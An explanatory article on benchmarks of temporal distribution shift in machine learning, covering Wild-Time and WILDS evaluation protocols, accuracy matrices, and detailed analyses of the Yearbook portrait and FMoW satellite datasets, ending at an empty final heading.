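# Benchmarks of distribution shift over time: training on earlier years and testing on later ones

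## How a benchmark built on dated data works

A machine learning model learns from existing data, and people then use it on data that come later. Benchmarks of distribution shift over time measure how much accuracy the model loses on the later data. Their builders take a collection of dated items, train a model on the earlier ones and test it on the later ones. For *Wild-Time*, a 2022 benchmark of five such collections, Yao, Choi and colleagues trained a small image classifier to tell male from female students in American high school yearbook portraits from 1930 to 1970. The classifier was right 98.0% of the time on other portraits from the same years and 79.5% of the time on portraits from 1971 to 2013, where random guessing would score about 50%. The task was the same in both tests, but hairstyles, glasses and the habit of smiling at the camera had changed.

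Such losses also occur in deployed systems. Yao and colleagues describe a model that estimated the incidence of flu from internet searches. It did very well in 2008 but predicted double the true figure in 2013.

Temporal distribution shift is a change over time in the data a model receives, so that later data differ from its training data. Each period t has its own probability distribution P_t over pairs of an input X (such as a photograph, a headline or a hospital record) and a label Y (the correct answer). If P_t were the same for every t, old data would be as useful as new data.

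### Three ways the data can change

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, but the probability of each label given the input, P(Y | X), stays the same. *The CLEAR Benchmark* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2022) sorts a decade of Flickr photographs by upload date, and its pictures of computers run from a 2004 Apple PowerBook to a 2011 MacBook Pro. A person in 2004 would have easily recognized the later machine as a computer, but a classifier trained only on the older designs may well have trouble doing so.

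The mix of labels can change too. Suppose a certain phrase occurs in 2% of physics titles and in 2% of computer science titles. If three papers in four are physics, a title with that phrase is probably physics, so a classifier should predict physics. If the proportions reverse over fifteen years, the best prediction becomes computer science, although neither field has changed how it writes titles. This is label shift, which the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) defines as a change in P(Y) while P(X | Y) stays constant. Label shift is common. In an appendix to *Wild-Time*, Yao and colleagues plotted the label proportions of their classification datasets over time, and the proportions changed in every dataset.

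The right label for the same input can also change. This is concept drift, a change in P(Y | X). On the preprint server arXiv, "neural network attack" was at first a popular keyword in the security community and later became more common in machine learning. A classifier that learned the older usage will put some newer papers in the wrong category. Facts can drift much faster than academic fields. One of the tests in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) consists of Wikipedia facts whose values changed between November 2025 and February 2026. It is paired with a control set of unchanged facts, because a model that learns the new values can forget some old ones that are still right.

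Papers differ in how they define "concept drift". Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, limit the term to changes in P(Y | X), whereas Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, use it for any change in the joint distribution of X and Y that affects a model's predictions. The narrower sense is more useful for telling the forms of shift apart. Holzinger and Colletti point out that these forms seldom occur alone. Over the decade of Flickr photographs, for example, camera designs changed, which is covariate shift, and the word "camera" also came to cover smartphones, which is closer to concept drift. An accuracy score combines the effects of all the changes and cannot separate them by itself.

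### How time differs from place

Much earlier work on distribution shift concerned place or source. For *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) trained tumour detectors on tissue slides from some hospitals and tested them on slides from another. They did the same with wildlife photographs from different camera traps. This is spatial domain shift, a difference between data sources that have no natural order. The researchers could have held out a different hospital without changing the nature of the test.

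Mixing data sources is an old remedy for distribution shift between them. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, describe an early handwriting contest that took its training samples from Census workers and its test samples from high school students. Systems with less than 1% error on the Census workers' writing did far worse on the students'. Yann LeCun then redistributed both groups of writers across the training and test sets to create MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Mixing works when samples from every source can be collected beforehand, which is impossible for next year's data. A random split of a dated collection puts later items into the training set, so the model is tested on items older than some of its training data, whereas a deployed model always faces data that came after its training.

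The order of the training and test periods affects the results. Thomas and colleagues tested this on three large collections of web text, the longest covering 2013 to 2025. For each year in each collection, they trained a separate language model of 411 million parameters and measured its prediction error on the text of every year. They then subtracted the error of the model trained on the test year itself, to correct for some years' text being harder to predict. The remaining error was smallest for neighbouring years and grew smoothly as the years got further apart. It was also larger when a model was trained on an earlier year and tested on a later one than in the reverse case, which matters because deployed models are always used on text from after their training period.

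Some of the drift in that experiment came from how people collected the text. The largest yearly change in all three collections was in 2017, when Common Crawl, their source archive, widened the range of sites it covered. Differences between years in a dated collection reflect changes in how the data was collected as well as changes in the world, and the two are hard to separate afterwards.

Time also lacks the clear boundaries that separate places such as hospitals. Calendar years are divisions made for convenience, and the data distribution may not change from one year to the next. Yao and colleagues explicitly allow for this in their definition, where P_t may equal P_(t−1). Methods that expect training data from distinct domains therefore need someone to decide how to divide the data first.

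The lack of future data also affects how models are tuned. For *WILDS*, Koh and colleagues chose training settings, such as when to stop training, on a validation set with its own shift, such as images from camera traps that appeared in neither the training nor the test data. For the fixed cut in *Wild-Time*, Yao and colleagues tuned on examples from the training years. This is closer to practice, but tuning then can't show whether a method copes with a shift.

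### Accuracy inside and outside the training years

Papers in this literature often report both in-distribution (ID) accuracy, which is accuracy on examples from the training years that the model did not train on, and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, which is accuracy on examples from later years. Yao and colleagues measure ID accuracy on a held-out 10% of each training period (20% for hospital records) and OOD accuracy on every example from the later periods. For the school portraits, ID accuracy is 98.0% and OOD accuracy is 79.5%, a gap of 18.5 points.

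A gap like this doesn't show how often models get worse on newer data, because the builders chose datasets that have one. *Wild-Time*, like *WILDS* before it, included only datasets on which performance fell substantially. Koh and colleagues list the datasets they rejected because the shift did little harm, including Amazon product reviews and Yelp restaurant reviews, each split by time. Scores also don't always fall as the test data gets later. When Thomas and colleagues gave two GPT-5.6 models questions grouped by year, accuracy declined over the years on predicting scientific citations but improved on questions about the news.

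For large language models, the boundary between training years and later years is less clear. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) reports how often models pick the answer that agrees with the current medical guideline, by the year of the guideline. Accuracy falls roughly linearly as guidelines get newer, with no sharp drop at a model's training cutoff. A plausible reason is that fewer documents cite a new guideline than an old one, so the training data cover the last years before the cutoff thinly, and models perform on those years somewhat as they do on later ones.

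### The accuracy matrix

Two numbers for one cut in time leave out most of what a dated collection can show. The fuller record is an accuracy matrix. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, used one for models that learn a sequence of tasks, and Lin and colleagues put periods of time where the tasks had been. Entry R(i, j) is the accuracy on period j of a model trained up to or on period i. Here is an invented example with three periods, in per cent:

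| Model trained up to | Tested on period 1 | Tested on period 2 | Tested on period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period 1 | 90 | 84 | 78 |
| Period 2 | 88 | 91 | 85 |
| Period 3 | 86 | 89 | 92 |

The top row shows one model's scores on successive periods. It scores 90 on the period it was trained on, 84 on the next and 78 on the one after. The diagonal holds the scores for models tested on the same period they were trained on. Scores to the right of the diagonal are for tests on later periods, and scores to the left are for tests on earlier ones.

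Three averages summarize the table. The same-period mean is the average of the diagonal, (90 + 91 + 92) / 3 = 91. The next-period mean averages the cells one step to the right of the diagonal. For N periods,

next-period mean = [R(1, 2) + R(2, 3) + … + R(N−1, N)] / (N−1),

which here is (84 + 85) / 2 = 84.5. The mean over all future cells takes in everything right of the diagonal, (84 + 78 + 85) / 3 = 82.3. Someone who retrains every period should look at 84.5. Someone who trains once and leaves the model running has more reason to look at the top row. The figure of 91 describes a model that only ever meets data from its own time, and it is the one that a conventional random split comes closest to reporting.

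Real matrices have the same general shape. In one that Lin and colleagues report for the Flickr photographs, the model trained on the first of ten periods scores 90% on its own period and 82% on the last.

Some names for these averages mean different things in different papers. Lin and colleagues use "forward transfer" for the mean over all future cells, which would be 82.3 here. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato use it for the next-task average minus the accuracy of an untrained model. If an untrained model scores 50, forward transfer by their definition is 34.5 for this table. Neither usage is wrong, but the two numbers are not comparable.

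Papers also differ in which data they use to train the model for each row. Holzinger and Colletti train each model on all data up to period i, as a company that retrains on its whole archive might. Thomas and colleagues train each model on a single year. Under the first scheme, later models have more training data, so a rise from 90 to 92 along the diagonal may be due only to the larger training set and not to differences between the periods.

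Reading the table across or down gives different measures of the loss. Across the top row, the accuracy of the model from period 1 falls from 90 to 78, a loss of 12 points. Down the last column, that model scores 78 on period 3, while the model from period 3 scores 92, a difference of 14 points. The second comparison keeps the test data fixed, and Koh and colleagues argue that only this kind of comparison isolates the effect of the shift. In the first, the later period might be easier or harder for every model. A model trained on data from the test period is called an oracle model. Nobody could have had it in time, but it shows what accuracy was attainable then, and Iovine and colleagues base their measures of adaptation on it. An oracle needs plenty of labelled data from the test period, so the ID–OOD gap is still the main number usually reported.

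### Eval-Fix and Eval-Stream

A full matrix requires a model for every period. Wild-Time's main protocol, Eval-Fix, is cheaper. It makes one cut at a period s, trains one model on everything up to s and tests it on each later period up to the last one, T. In the notation of the matrix, with each row trained on all data so far, it reports

Average = [R(s, s+1) + R(s, s+2) + … + R(s, T)] / (T − s)

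Worst = the smallest of R(s, s+1), R(s, s+2), …, R(s, T).

These formulas use a single row. With the cut after period 1, the invented example gives an average of (84 + 78) / 2 = 81 and a worst-period score of 78. The worst-period score is included because the average can be good even when one year is very bad.

The gap between ID and OOD accuracy depends on where the data is cut into training and test periods. In the example, a cut after period 1 gives an ID accuracy of 90 and an OOD average of 81, a gap of 9 points. A cut after period 2 gives an ID accuracy of (88 + 91) / 2 = 89.5 and an OOD accuracy of 85, a gap of 4.5 points. According to the appendix to *Wild-Time*, Yao and colleagues tried cuts that left between 40% and 80% of the data for training, trained an ordinary model for each, and kept the cut with the largest gap. This is reasonable for a test bed, since methods need room to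 show an improvement. But it makes the published gaps the largest found in the search, not estimates of the typical drop in accuracy as a model ages.

Eval-Stream, the second protocol, imitates a team that updates its model regularly. It trains up to each period i in turn and tests on the next K periods:

Average(i) = [R(i, i+1) + … + R(i, i+K)] / K

Worst(i) = the smallest of R(i, i+1), …, R(i, i+K).

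The reported scores are the means of Average(i) and Worst(i) over all starting periods i that have K periods after them. With K = 1, the average is the next-period mean, 84.5 in the example. With K = 2, only the first model has enough later periods, and the average drops to 81. A larger K includes more distant periods, which tend to be harder, so scores with different K are not comparable. Yao and colleagues set K to ten years for the school portraits, six for satellite images and for arXiv titles, three for news headlines, and a single three-year block for hospital records.

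Lin and colleagues favour a stricter stream, in which all the labelled data from a period serve first as the test set and later as training data. Every example is eventually used for training, so no unused data remain for testing a model on the past, and the left-hand side of the matrix can't be filled in.

### The methods that the benchmarks compare

Empirical risk minimization (ERM), the ordinary way to train a model, chooses the model f with the smallest average error on the training set, [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)] / n, where ℓ is a penalty for a wrong prediction. It doesn't use dates, so a portrait from 1931 counts as much as one from 1970.

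Invariant learning methods such as CORAL, IRM and GroupDRO aim to learn features or predictors that work equally well in every training domain, on the assumption that what holds in all of them will probably hold in a new one. These methods were developed for shifts between sources and need a domain label for each example, so Yao and colleagues divide the timeline into overlapping windows and treat each window as a domain.

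Continual learning updates one model on data that arrive in sequence while trying to avoid catastrophic forgetting, the loss of what the model learned earlier. Plain fine-tuning continues training on each new period's data without any safeguard against forgetting. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) and synaptic intelligence (SI) limit changes to parameters that mattered for earlier data, while A-GEM stores old examples and adjusts each update to maintain average performance on them. Most of this work aims to preserve performance on earlier data, but a temporal benchmark tests the model on later data.

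Self-supervised pretraining trains a network without labels before ordinary training on the labelled examples. SimCLR trains the network to give similar internal representations to two altered copies of one picture, such as a cropped copy and a blurred one, and SwAV trains it to assign such copies to the same cluster. These methods are attractive because unlabelled pictures are plentiful and earlier studies had linked features learned this way to better accuracy under other kinds of shift.

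Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) changes only the end of the process, by averaging the parameter values from several points in training into one model. This adds almost no computation. Averaged models tend to do better on new data from the same distribution as the training set, but that does not establish whether they do better on data from another decade.

Unlike these families, temporal domain generalization tries to predict how the data will change. It uses the order of past periods to prepare a model for a future period from which it has no data.

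## Yearbook: American school portraits from 1905 to 2013

The school portraits in *Wild-Time* come from a collection that computer vision researchers built to study history. In *A Century of Portraits*, Ginosar, Rakelly and colleagues (2015) wanted to measure changes in appearance that people rarely write down, such as how students wore their hair or how broadly they smiled. Yearbooks suit this purpose because American high schools have printed portraits of their graduating classes in much the same format for over a century, so most of the change from one decade to the next is in the students themselves.

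### Collecting and aligning the portraits

Ginosar and colleagues downloaded 949 yearbooks that local libraries had scanned, using library websites and the Internet Archive. The yearbooks came from 128 schools in 27 states. The researchers picked out the pages of senior-class portraits by hand and converted them to greyscale for consistency. Software then cropped each face, located its landmarks and estimated which way the head was turned. The researchers discarded portraits of students who were not facing forward, then stretched, rotated and shifted the remaining faces to align their landmarks with those of an average face. This left 37,921 portraits from 814 yearbooks.

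The collection averages only seven or eight yearbooks per year. Students in one yearbook share a school and probably a photographer, so a year's portraits are less varied than their number suggests. The student population also changed. Ginosar and colleagues note that fewer than 10% of American 18-year-olds graduated from high school in the early 1900s, against almost 50% by the end of the 1960s, and that high schools left out most African Americans until the middle of the century. Drift in the portraits therefore reflects both new fashions and a change in who the students were.

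### Smiles, hair and glasses

The researchers measured smiles by calculating the curvature of each student's lips. Average curvature rose quickly from the 1900s to the 1950s, dipped between the 1950s and the 1960s, and then rose again. Women smiled more than men on average in every decade.

In the expanded journal version, Ginosar, Rakelly and colleagues (2017) also analyzed glasses and men's hair. Glasses were more common among male students, and the popularity of glasses dipped when contact lenses improved. Long hair and afros spread among male students after 1960, and the afro was most popular from the late 1960s to the late 1970s. For women, the researchers used a clustering algorithm to find the typical hairstyles of each decade, including finger waves in the 1930s, flipped hair in the 1960s, perms in the 1980s and 1990s, and long straight hair in the 2000s.

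These changes are regular enough to date a photograph. The researchers trained networks to choose the year of a portrait from 83 possible years, and the median error was four years for women and six for men. They suggest that men are harder to date because short hair and a suit were the default throughout the century. They also checked whether the networks were relying on traces of printing and scanning. A network that saw only patches of background from the women's portraits chose the right year 2.8% of the time, compared with 10.9% for the full portraits and 1.2% for random guessing. Most of the information about the date was therefore in the people, but the way each book was produced also left some trace.

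### What the gender label stands for

Every portrait in the collection is labeled male or female, and predicting this label later became the benchmark task. Ginosar and colleagues assigned the labels with a classifier that used the edges and outlines in each picture, and they sent the cases where its confidence was below 90% to paid crowd workers. The label therefore records how a student looked to a program or a stranger decades later, rather than how the student identified. Yao and colleagues call it gender, while Holzinger and Colletti call it sex.

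The label is useful for a benchmark of drift because the same two categories apply in every year. A model that scores well on later portraits has found visual cues that still predict the label after fashions have changed. But the label can't represent a student's gender identity. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the task excludes nonbinary people, may misgender transgender people and may reinforce harmful norms.

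The labelling method could also affect the scores. If the labelling classifier confidently marked a long-haired boy from 1975 as female, a model that correctly recognized him as male would be scored as wrong. Such mistakes would matter most in years when hairstyles departed from the usual pattern, when a model trained on older portraits is also likely to struggle.

### The cut at 1970

For *Wild-Time*, Yao and colleagues shrank the portraits from 96 by 96 pixels to 32 by 32. They dropped the years 1905 to 1929, which had few pictures, and trained on the portraits up to 1970. Their model was a small network with four convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole image.

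With ordinary training (ERM), accuracy fell from 97.99% on the training years to 79.50% on the later years, averaged over three runs that differed only in their random seed, which controls chance elements of training such as the initial weights. In the worst year, accuracy averaged 63.09%. The standard deviation across the runs was 1.40 points for the training years and 6.23 points for the later years, so networks with similar accuracy on portraits from before the cut can differ considerably on portraits from after it.

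With three runs and a standard deviation of 6.23 points, the standard error of the mean is about 6.23 / √3 = 3.6 points. The drop of 18.5 points is about five times as large, so it is not due to the choice of random seeds. An improvement of three or four points by some other method could easily be due to chance.

Part of the 18.5-point drop may come from testing on unfamiliar yearbooks rather than from the passage of time. Yao and colleagues chose the held-out portraits at random, so most of those students probably had classmates from the same yearbook in the training set, while the later portraits all come from yearbooks the model has never seen. Ginosar and colleagues guarded against such overlap in their experiment on predicting a portrait's year by keeping training and test portraits from the same school at least ten years apart. Holding out whole yearbooks from 1930 to 1970 would show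 how much of the drop is due to the passage of time.

A model trained on portraits from all years scored 94.57% on the later portraits, so they are not simply harder to classify. That score is probably inflated, because the test set contains every later portrait and the training set seems to have included most of them.

### Why papers give different numbers of portraits

Papers that use this collection cite several different sizes for it, sometimes within the same paper. The numbers fit together as follows:

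| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 154,976 or 168,055 | All senior portraits in the 949 yearbooks, as counted in 2015 and in 2017 |
| 37,921 | Portraits facing forward, 1905 to 2013 |
| 37,189 | Portraits facing forward, 1930 to 2013 |
| 33,431 | The 90% of those 37,189 set aside for training |

Yao and colleagues report 33,431 examples from 1930 to 2013 in their text, but their counts by period show that this figure covers only the training portion. For the split at 1970, the training, validation and test counts also add up to 828 more portraits than the dataset contains. That is the number of portraits from 1970, so that year is counted on both sides of the split. If the experiments used the same division, training on one of the 44 test years would have raised the average accuracy on later portraits by roughly 0.4 points.

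### Accuracy by test year

Yao and colleagues report that accuracy on portraits taken after 1970 fluctuates considerably from year to year instead of declining steadily. Models do better on portraits from 1991 to 1996 than on those from 1981 to 1986, although the later group is ten years further from the training data. On their satellite images and hospital records, by contrast, accuracy falls as the test data get later.

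The date of a portrait affects the model only through what is in the picture. Styles can go out of fashion and come back, so a cue that fails in one decade may work again in the next. A network trained on portraits from 1930 to 1970 could well learn to associate short hair with the label male, since few men in its training data had long hair. It would then misclassify many long-haired men in the following years, and its accuracy would recover once men cut their hair again.

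This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is incomplete. Because the scores recovered, the cause should be a change that later reversed. Smiles became steadily broader after the 1960s, so they can't account for the recovery alone. Perms were typical of both the 1980s and the 1990s. The afro became popular and then declined, but it was already in decline by the end of the 1970s, a little too early to explain the low scores from 1981 to 1986. Glasses are another candidate, because their popularity rose and fell, and it differed between men and women. A change in which schools contributed yearbooks could also have lowered the scores for a few years. Yao and colleagues report finding no good way to identify the causes of sudden shifts in their data. Counting the errors separately for men and women, and for long and short hair, would be a sensible start.

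Accuracy can fluctuate like this and still decline overall. Holzinger and Colletti compared network architectures on all 37,921 portraits and found that accuracy tends to fall as the gap between training and test years grows. This tendency appears over many pairs of years, and a single model can depart from it for a decade.

### Gradual self-training

Two years before *Wild-Time*, *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Kumar, Ma and Liang, 2020) used the portraits to study how a model might keep up with slow change without new labels. The paper sorted the portraits by date and gave labels only for the first 2,000, from 1905 to 1935. The model could also use the next 14,000, up to 1969, without labels. The aim was to classify the following 2,000, from 1969 to 1973.

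Their method, gradual self-training, works like this:

1. Train a network on labelled portraits from the earliest period.
2. Take the next 2,000 portraits by date and use the network to predict their labels. These predictions are called pseudolabels.
3. Discard the 10% of portraits on which the network is least confident.
4. Train the network on the rest as if the pseudolabels were correct.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with the next 2,000 portraits, and finish with unlabelled portraits from the target period.

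The idea is that styles change little from one batch to the next, so most pseudolabels are right and the network can learn the new styles from them. After several decades of change, too many pseudolabels would be wrong. Kumar and colleagues compared the method with three alternatives, running each five times:

| Method | Unlabelled portraits used | Accuracy on 1969–1973 (%), with 90% confidence interval |
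|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | None | 75.3 ± 1.6 |
| Direct self-training | Target period only | 76.9 ± 2.1 |
| Pooled self-training | All periods, mixed together | 78.9 ± 3.0 |
| Gradual self-training | All periods, in order of date | 83.8 ± 0.8 |

Pooled and gradual self-training use the same portraits, so the 4.9-point difference between them comes from using the portraits in chronological order. Gradual self-training's 6.9-point advantage over direct self-training is less robust. When the researchers trained every method for 50% more passes over the data, direct self-training rose to 80.7% while gradual self-training stayed at about 84%.

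Regularization, which limits how closely a network can fit its training data, was essential. In a separate comparison, gradual self-training scored 82.6% with it and 76.5% without it. Pseudolabels are the network's own latest predictions, so without regularization the network can fit them perfectly and hardly change.

Kumar and colleagues also proved a limit on how much can go wrong in one step. For linear classifiers, and leaving out a term that shrinks as the number of portraits grows,

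new loss ≤ [2 / (1 − ρR)] × old loss + α*.

Here ρ is the furthest that examples of either class move between two periods, and 1/R is the margin, the distance the classifier is trained to keep between the examples and its decision boundary. The term α* is the lowest loss that any classifier of this kind could achieve in the new period. The result holds only if ρ is smaller than the margin, so the steps must be small. Direct adaptation has no such guarantee, and the researchers construct a case in which it gets every example wrong after two steps.

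The formula guarantees very little for the portraits. The multiplier is at least 2, so after seven steps the limit is at least 128 times the initial loss, which is above 100% even for an initial loss of 2%. The proof also assumes that the proportion of each label stays constant, but Kumar and colleagues found that the proportion of women in the portraits varied over time. The evidence for gradual self-training on this collection therefore comes from the experiment.

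Gradual self-training needs pictures from the years it is meant to handle, but not their labels. Under temporal domain generalization, a model prepared in 1970 for the portraits of 1985 can't use any portraits from after 1970, so gradual self-training would have to stop at that year. The method suits a system already in use, which receives new unlabelled pictures every year and can be updated as they arrive.

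Its scores are also not comparable with those in *Wild-Time*. Kumar and colleagues trained their first network on only 1,000 labelled portraits, keeping the other 1,000 for validation, and their target period ends in 1973, before most of Wild-Time's test years. Studies of gradual self-training also divide the collection differently from one another. *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2022) uses labelled portraits from 1905 to 1930 and a target period of 2010 to 2013, with about 34,000 unlabelled portraits in between.

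## FMoW-Time: satellite images from 2002 to 2017

The task in FMoW-Time, the second image dataset in *Wild-Time*, is to identify how a building or piece of land is used from one satellite image. These images change over time for more reasons than school portraits do, because people put up new buildings, companies launch new satellites, and each year's images show a different set of places.

The images come from *Functional Map of the World* (Christie, Fendley and colleagues, 2017), a dataset built to train models that recognize what buildings and land are used for. It contains 1,047,691 image files from 207 countries and territories. About half are ordinary colour images, and the rest show the same views with extra bands of light. The benchmarks use the colour images and 62 categories, including airports, barns, hospitals, solar farms and single-unit housing.

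### Choosing and dating the images

Christie and colleagues took candidate locations from volunteer-made maps. They dropped locations that were too close together, usually within 500 metres, and limited categories that were concentrated in a few parts of the world. Crowd workers then checked satellite pictures to confirm that each location contained what the map indicated. The researchers searched the archive of DigitalGlobe, a satellite company, for images of the confirmed locations and discarded about 30% of them as too cloudy. A more trusted group of annotators then drew a box around the relevant building or land in each remaining image. This last step matters for a benchmark of change because a map usually gives only the current use of a site, which may not match a picture taken ten years earlier.

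Every image has an exact date and time, but the first and last images of a place are on average just 3.8 years apart, and about a fifth of the places have only one image. Images from 2004 and 2016 therefore mostly show different places.

Coverage is also uneven across countries. The United States has 18,750 image sequences, France has 7,470 and Nigeria has 383. Most of the barns are in Europe, where volunteers had mapped more of them. Few of the wind farms are in the United States because crowd workers rejected many American candidates. The thin towers are probably hard to make out from directly overhead, which would explain the rejections.

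One experiment shows how closely the labels are tied to the circumstances in which the images were collected. The researchers trained a network without pictures, using only information such as location, date, viewing angle and image size. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, averaged only 0.193 over all categories but reached 0.625 for flooded roads. A network that used only the pictures scored 0.296 for flooded roads. Floods happen at particular places and times, and the researchers had found some of their rarer categories through data from humanitarian campaigns.

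### How WILDS split the data by year

For *WILDS*, first released in 2020, Koh and colleagues used 141,696 of the colour images and treated each as a separate example. They trained on 76,863 images from 2002 to 2012, used images from 2013 to 2015 for tuning, and tested on 22,108 images from 2016 and 2017. They measured in-distribution accuracy on other images from before 2013.

Christie and colleagues had assigned each place to a training, validation or test group, and Koh and colleagues kept those groups separate, so the ID and OOD test images both show places absent from the training images. The ID test for the school portraits lacks this safeguard.

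The classifier was a DenseNet-121, a standard image network, which had already learned from ordinary photographs. With ordinary training (ERM), its accuracy was as follows:

| Later images tested | Accuracy before 2013, same group of places (%) | Accuracy on the later images (%) | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation places, 2013–2015 | 61.2 | 59.5 | 1.7 |
| Test places, 2016–2017 | 59.7 | 53.0 | 6.7 |
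| Test places, 2017 only | 59.7 | 48.1 | 11.6 |

Accuracy hardly changed in the first three years and then fell quickly. The score for 2013 to 2015 is slightly inflated, because Koh and colleagues used those images to decide when to stop training.

### The fall in Africa

Koh and colleagues also scored each of five world regions separately, since a model meant to support aid and policy should work where data are scarce. Their headline measure, worst-region accuracy, is the score in whichever region does worst. It fell from 58.3% before 2013 to 32.3% in 2016 and 2017, a drop of 26.0 points. The regional scores show that almost all regions declined far less than this:

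| Region | Before 2013 (%) | 2016–2017 (%) | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 69.1 | 32.3 | 36.8 |
| Oceania | 69.9 | 59.1 | 10.8 |
| Americas | 61.4 | 55.7 | 5.7 |
| Asia | 58.9 | 55.4 | 3.5 |
| Europe | 58.4 | 55.6 | 2.8 |

The drop of 26.0 points compares Africa's later score with the earlier score of a different region. Africa was one of the two best regions before 2013, so its own score fell by more than 26.0 points.

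Africa also accounts for much of the fall in average accuracy. The other four regions scored between 55% and 59% on the later images, so the overall average of 53.0% implies that roughly one test image in nine came from Africa. Without those images, the average would have fallen by about 4 points instead of 6.7.

The cause is uncertain. Koh and colleagues found that the mix of categories in Africa differs greatly from the mix elsewhere, with fewer recreational facilities and more single-unit housing, but they found no comparable difference between images from before and after 2013. A constant difference between Africa and other regions can't by itself explain the result, because the same model did well on African images from before 2013. A shortage of training images doesn't fully explain it either, because Oceania had the fewest of any region and still had the highest score in 2016 and 2017.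 The African images may have changed, either because the continent was developing quickly or because the later images show different kinds of places.

### A control trained on later images

The later images might simply have been harder to classify. To check this, Koh and colleagues trained another model on the same number of images, half from before 2013 and half from 2013 onwards:

| Test images | Trained on 2002–2012 (%) | Trained on both periods (%) |
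|---|---|---|
| 2016–2017, average | 53.0 | 57.4 |
| 2017 only | 48.1 | 54.3 |
| 2016–2017, worst region | 32.3 | 48.6 |

Training on later images recovered 4.4 of the 6.7 points lost on average, and 16.3 of the 26.0 points lost in the worst region. Most of the loss was therefore due to the shift. The rest could be because the later images are somewhat harder, or because half a training set of recent images is not enough.

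The control can't show which change in the data caused the loss, because the later training data added newer buildings, images from newer satellites and recent views of Africa all at once.

### Wild-Time's version and its smaller fall

Yao and colleagues reused the WILDS images for *Wild-Time* but scored them by year instead of by region. With ordinary training, accuracy fell from 58.07% on the training years to 54.07% on the later years, and to 46.00% in the worst year. The average drop of 4 points is the smallest in the benchmark, but it is too large to be noise, since the standard deviation between runs was at most 0.25 points. The invariant and continual learning methods all averaged lower than ordinary training on the later years.

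The main text of *Wild-Time* describes a model trained on images up to 2015 and tested on images from 2016 and 2017, but the image counts in its appendix point to an earlier split. The appendix lists 76,863 training images, which matches the WILDS training set up to 2012, and 42,023 test images, which matches the total from 2013 to 2017. The paper's graph of accuracy by test year also starts in 2013.

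The scores are also more consistent with the earlier cutoff between training and test years. The benchmark weights each test year equally, so with only two test years, an average of 54.07% and a worst year of 46.00% would mean 62.14% in the other year, well above the accuracy on the training years. With five test years, the other four would average 56.09%, which is more plausible.

If the cut comes after 2012, the two benchmarks agree closely. The average fall from 2013 to 2017 is about 4.3 points in WILDS and 4.0 in *Wild-Time*. In the worst year, the fall in *Wild-Time* was 12.1 points, close to the 11.6 points that Koh and colleagues found for 2017. The small average fall in *Wild-Time* thus combines three years of little change with a much sharper decline at the end.

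About 83% of the training images date from 2009 to 2012, shortly before the first test years, which may help explain the slow start.

### What changes along with the year

The ground itself changes as towns grow, farms adopt different methods and buildings acquire new uses. Koh and colleagues expected this to happen gradually. The categories are fairly stable (an airport has the same label in 2005 and 2017), so most of this drift should be covariate shift. No published score in either benchmark isolates the effect of this drift.

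The images come from four satellites with different instruments, and one of them, WorldView-3, began operating only in 2014. Koh and colleagues checked whether accuracy fell suddenly when its images appeared, but found a gradual decline. That is evidence against an abrupt effect, but the satellite's effect could have been gradual if it supplied a growing share of the images. A better test would compare early and late images with the same viewing angle and level of detail, both of which Christie and colleagues recorded.

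A field looks different in January and July, but this should matter little if every year has a similar mix of months. However, 2017, the year with the lowest accuracy in WILDS, probably lacks most of the northern autumn. The public competition based on the collection opened on 14 September 2017, so the images from that year presumably predate it. Researchers could use the exact dates to compare the same months in different years, but an average for the whole year can't isolate the effect of the season.

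Both test sets in WILDS contain only places absent from the training data, but the two sets may not cover the same places. Some test places have images from both before and after 2013. Comparing accuracy on those places alone would remove the effect of the changing mix of places, although new satellites and different seasons could still affect the result.

Changes of place cause a further problem when researchers retrain a model year by year. In *Wild-Time*, the training images up to 2012 come from Christie and colleagues' training places, while the images from 2013 to 2015 come only from their validation places, and those from 2016 and 2017 only from their test places. A model trained on 2010 and tested on 2011 will often be tested on places that were in its training data, but if the test year is 2013, every place is new. The places change completely again between 2015 and 2016. Accuracy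 could therefore fall in 2013 and again in 2016 even if nothing on the ground had changed.

This affects any accuracy matrix built from the data. Iovine and colleagues built such a matrix with the official *Wild-Time* code, and they describe the drift in FMoW-Time as a mixture of temporal and spatial factors. Their estimate that one fine-tuned model stays usable for about five years probably includes the effects of both switches.

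### How much place matters

Zhang, Betti and colleagues (2026), in *OT on the Map*, studied spatial domain shift in the same collection. They selected 152,196 images from 25 countries, trained a model on each country and tested it on the others. They compared each score with that of a model trained on the target country, much as studies of shift over time use an oracle model.

The researchers wanted to predict the loss from a measure of distance between two countries. They used optimal transport, which matches one set of points to another so that the total distance between matched points is as small as possible. Each point was a list of numbers representing an image's location. A network trained on geotagged Flickr photographs produced these numbers from the latitude and longitude, and they reflect what places there tend to look like.

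Countries that were further apart by this measure tended to have larger losses, with a rank correlation of about 0.65 in magnitude (1 would be a perfect ordering). Location alone therefore helps considerably to predict how well a land-use model will transfer. Geographic distance was a weaker predictor across the study's datasets.

The correlation shows how well the measure ranks the losses but not how large they are, so it can't be compared directly with the 6.7-point fall over time. The WILDS scores allow a rough comparison. On images from before 2013, the same model was 11.5 points more accurate in Oceania than in Europe, a larger difference than the average fall over time. Some of that difference may be because images from Oceania are easier to classify, not because of spatial shift.

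The effects of time and place interact. The model did not perform poorly on African images from before 2013, and the large gap between regions appeared only when it was tested on later images. Koh and colleagues drew the same conclusion from a control experiment in which training on images from both periods greatly reduced the gap.

### Recent work on the time split

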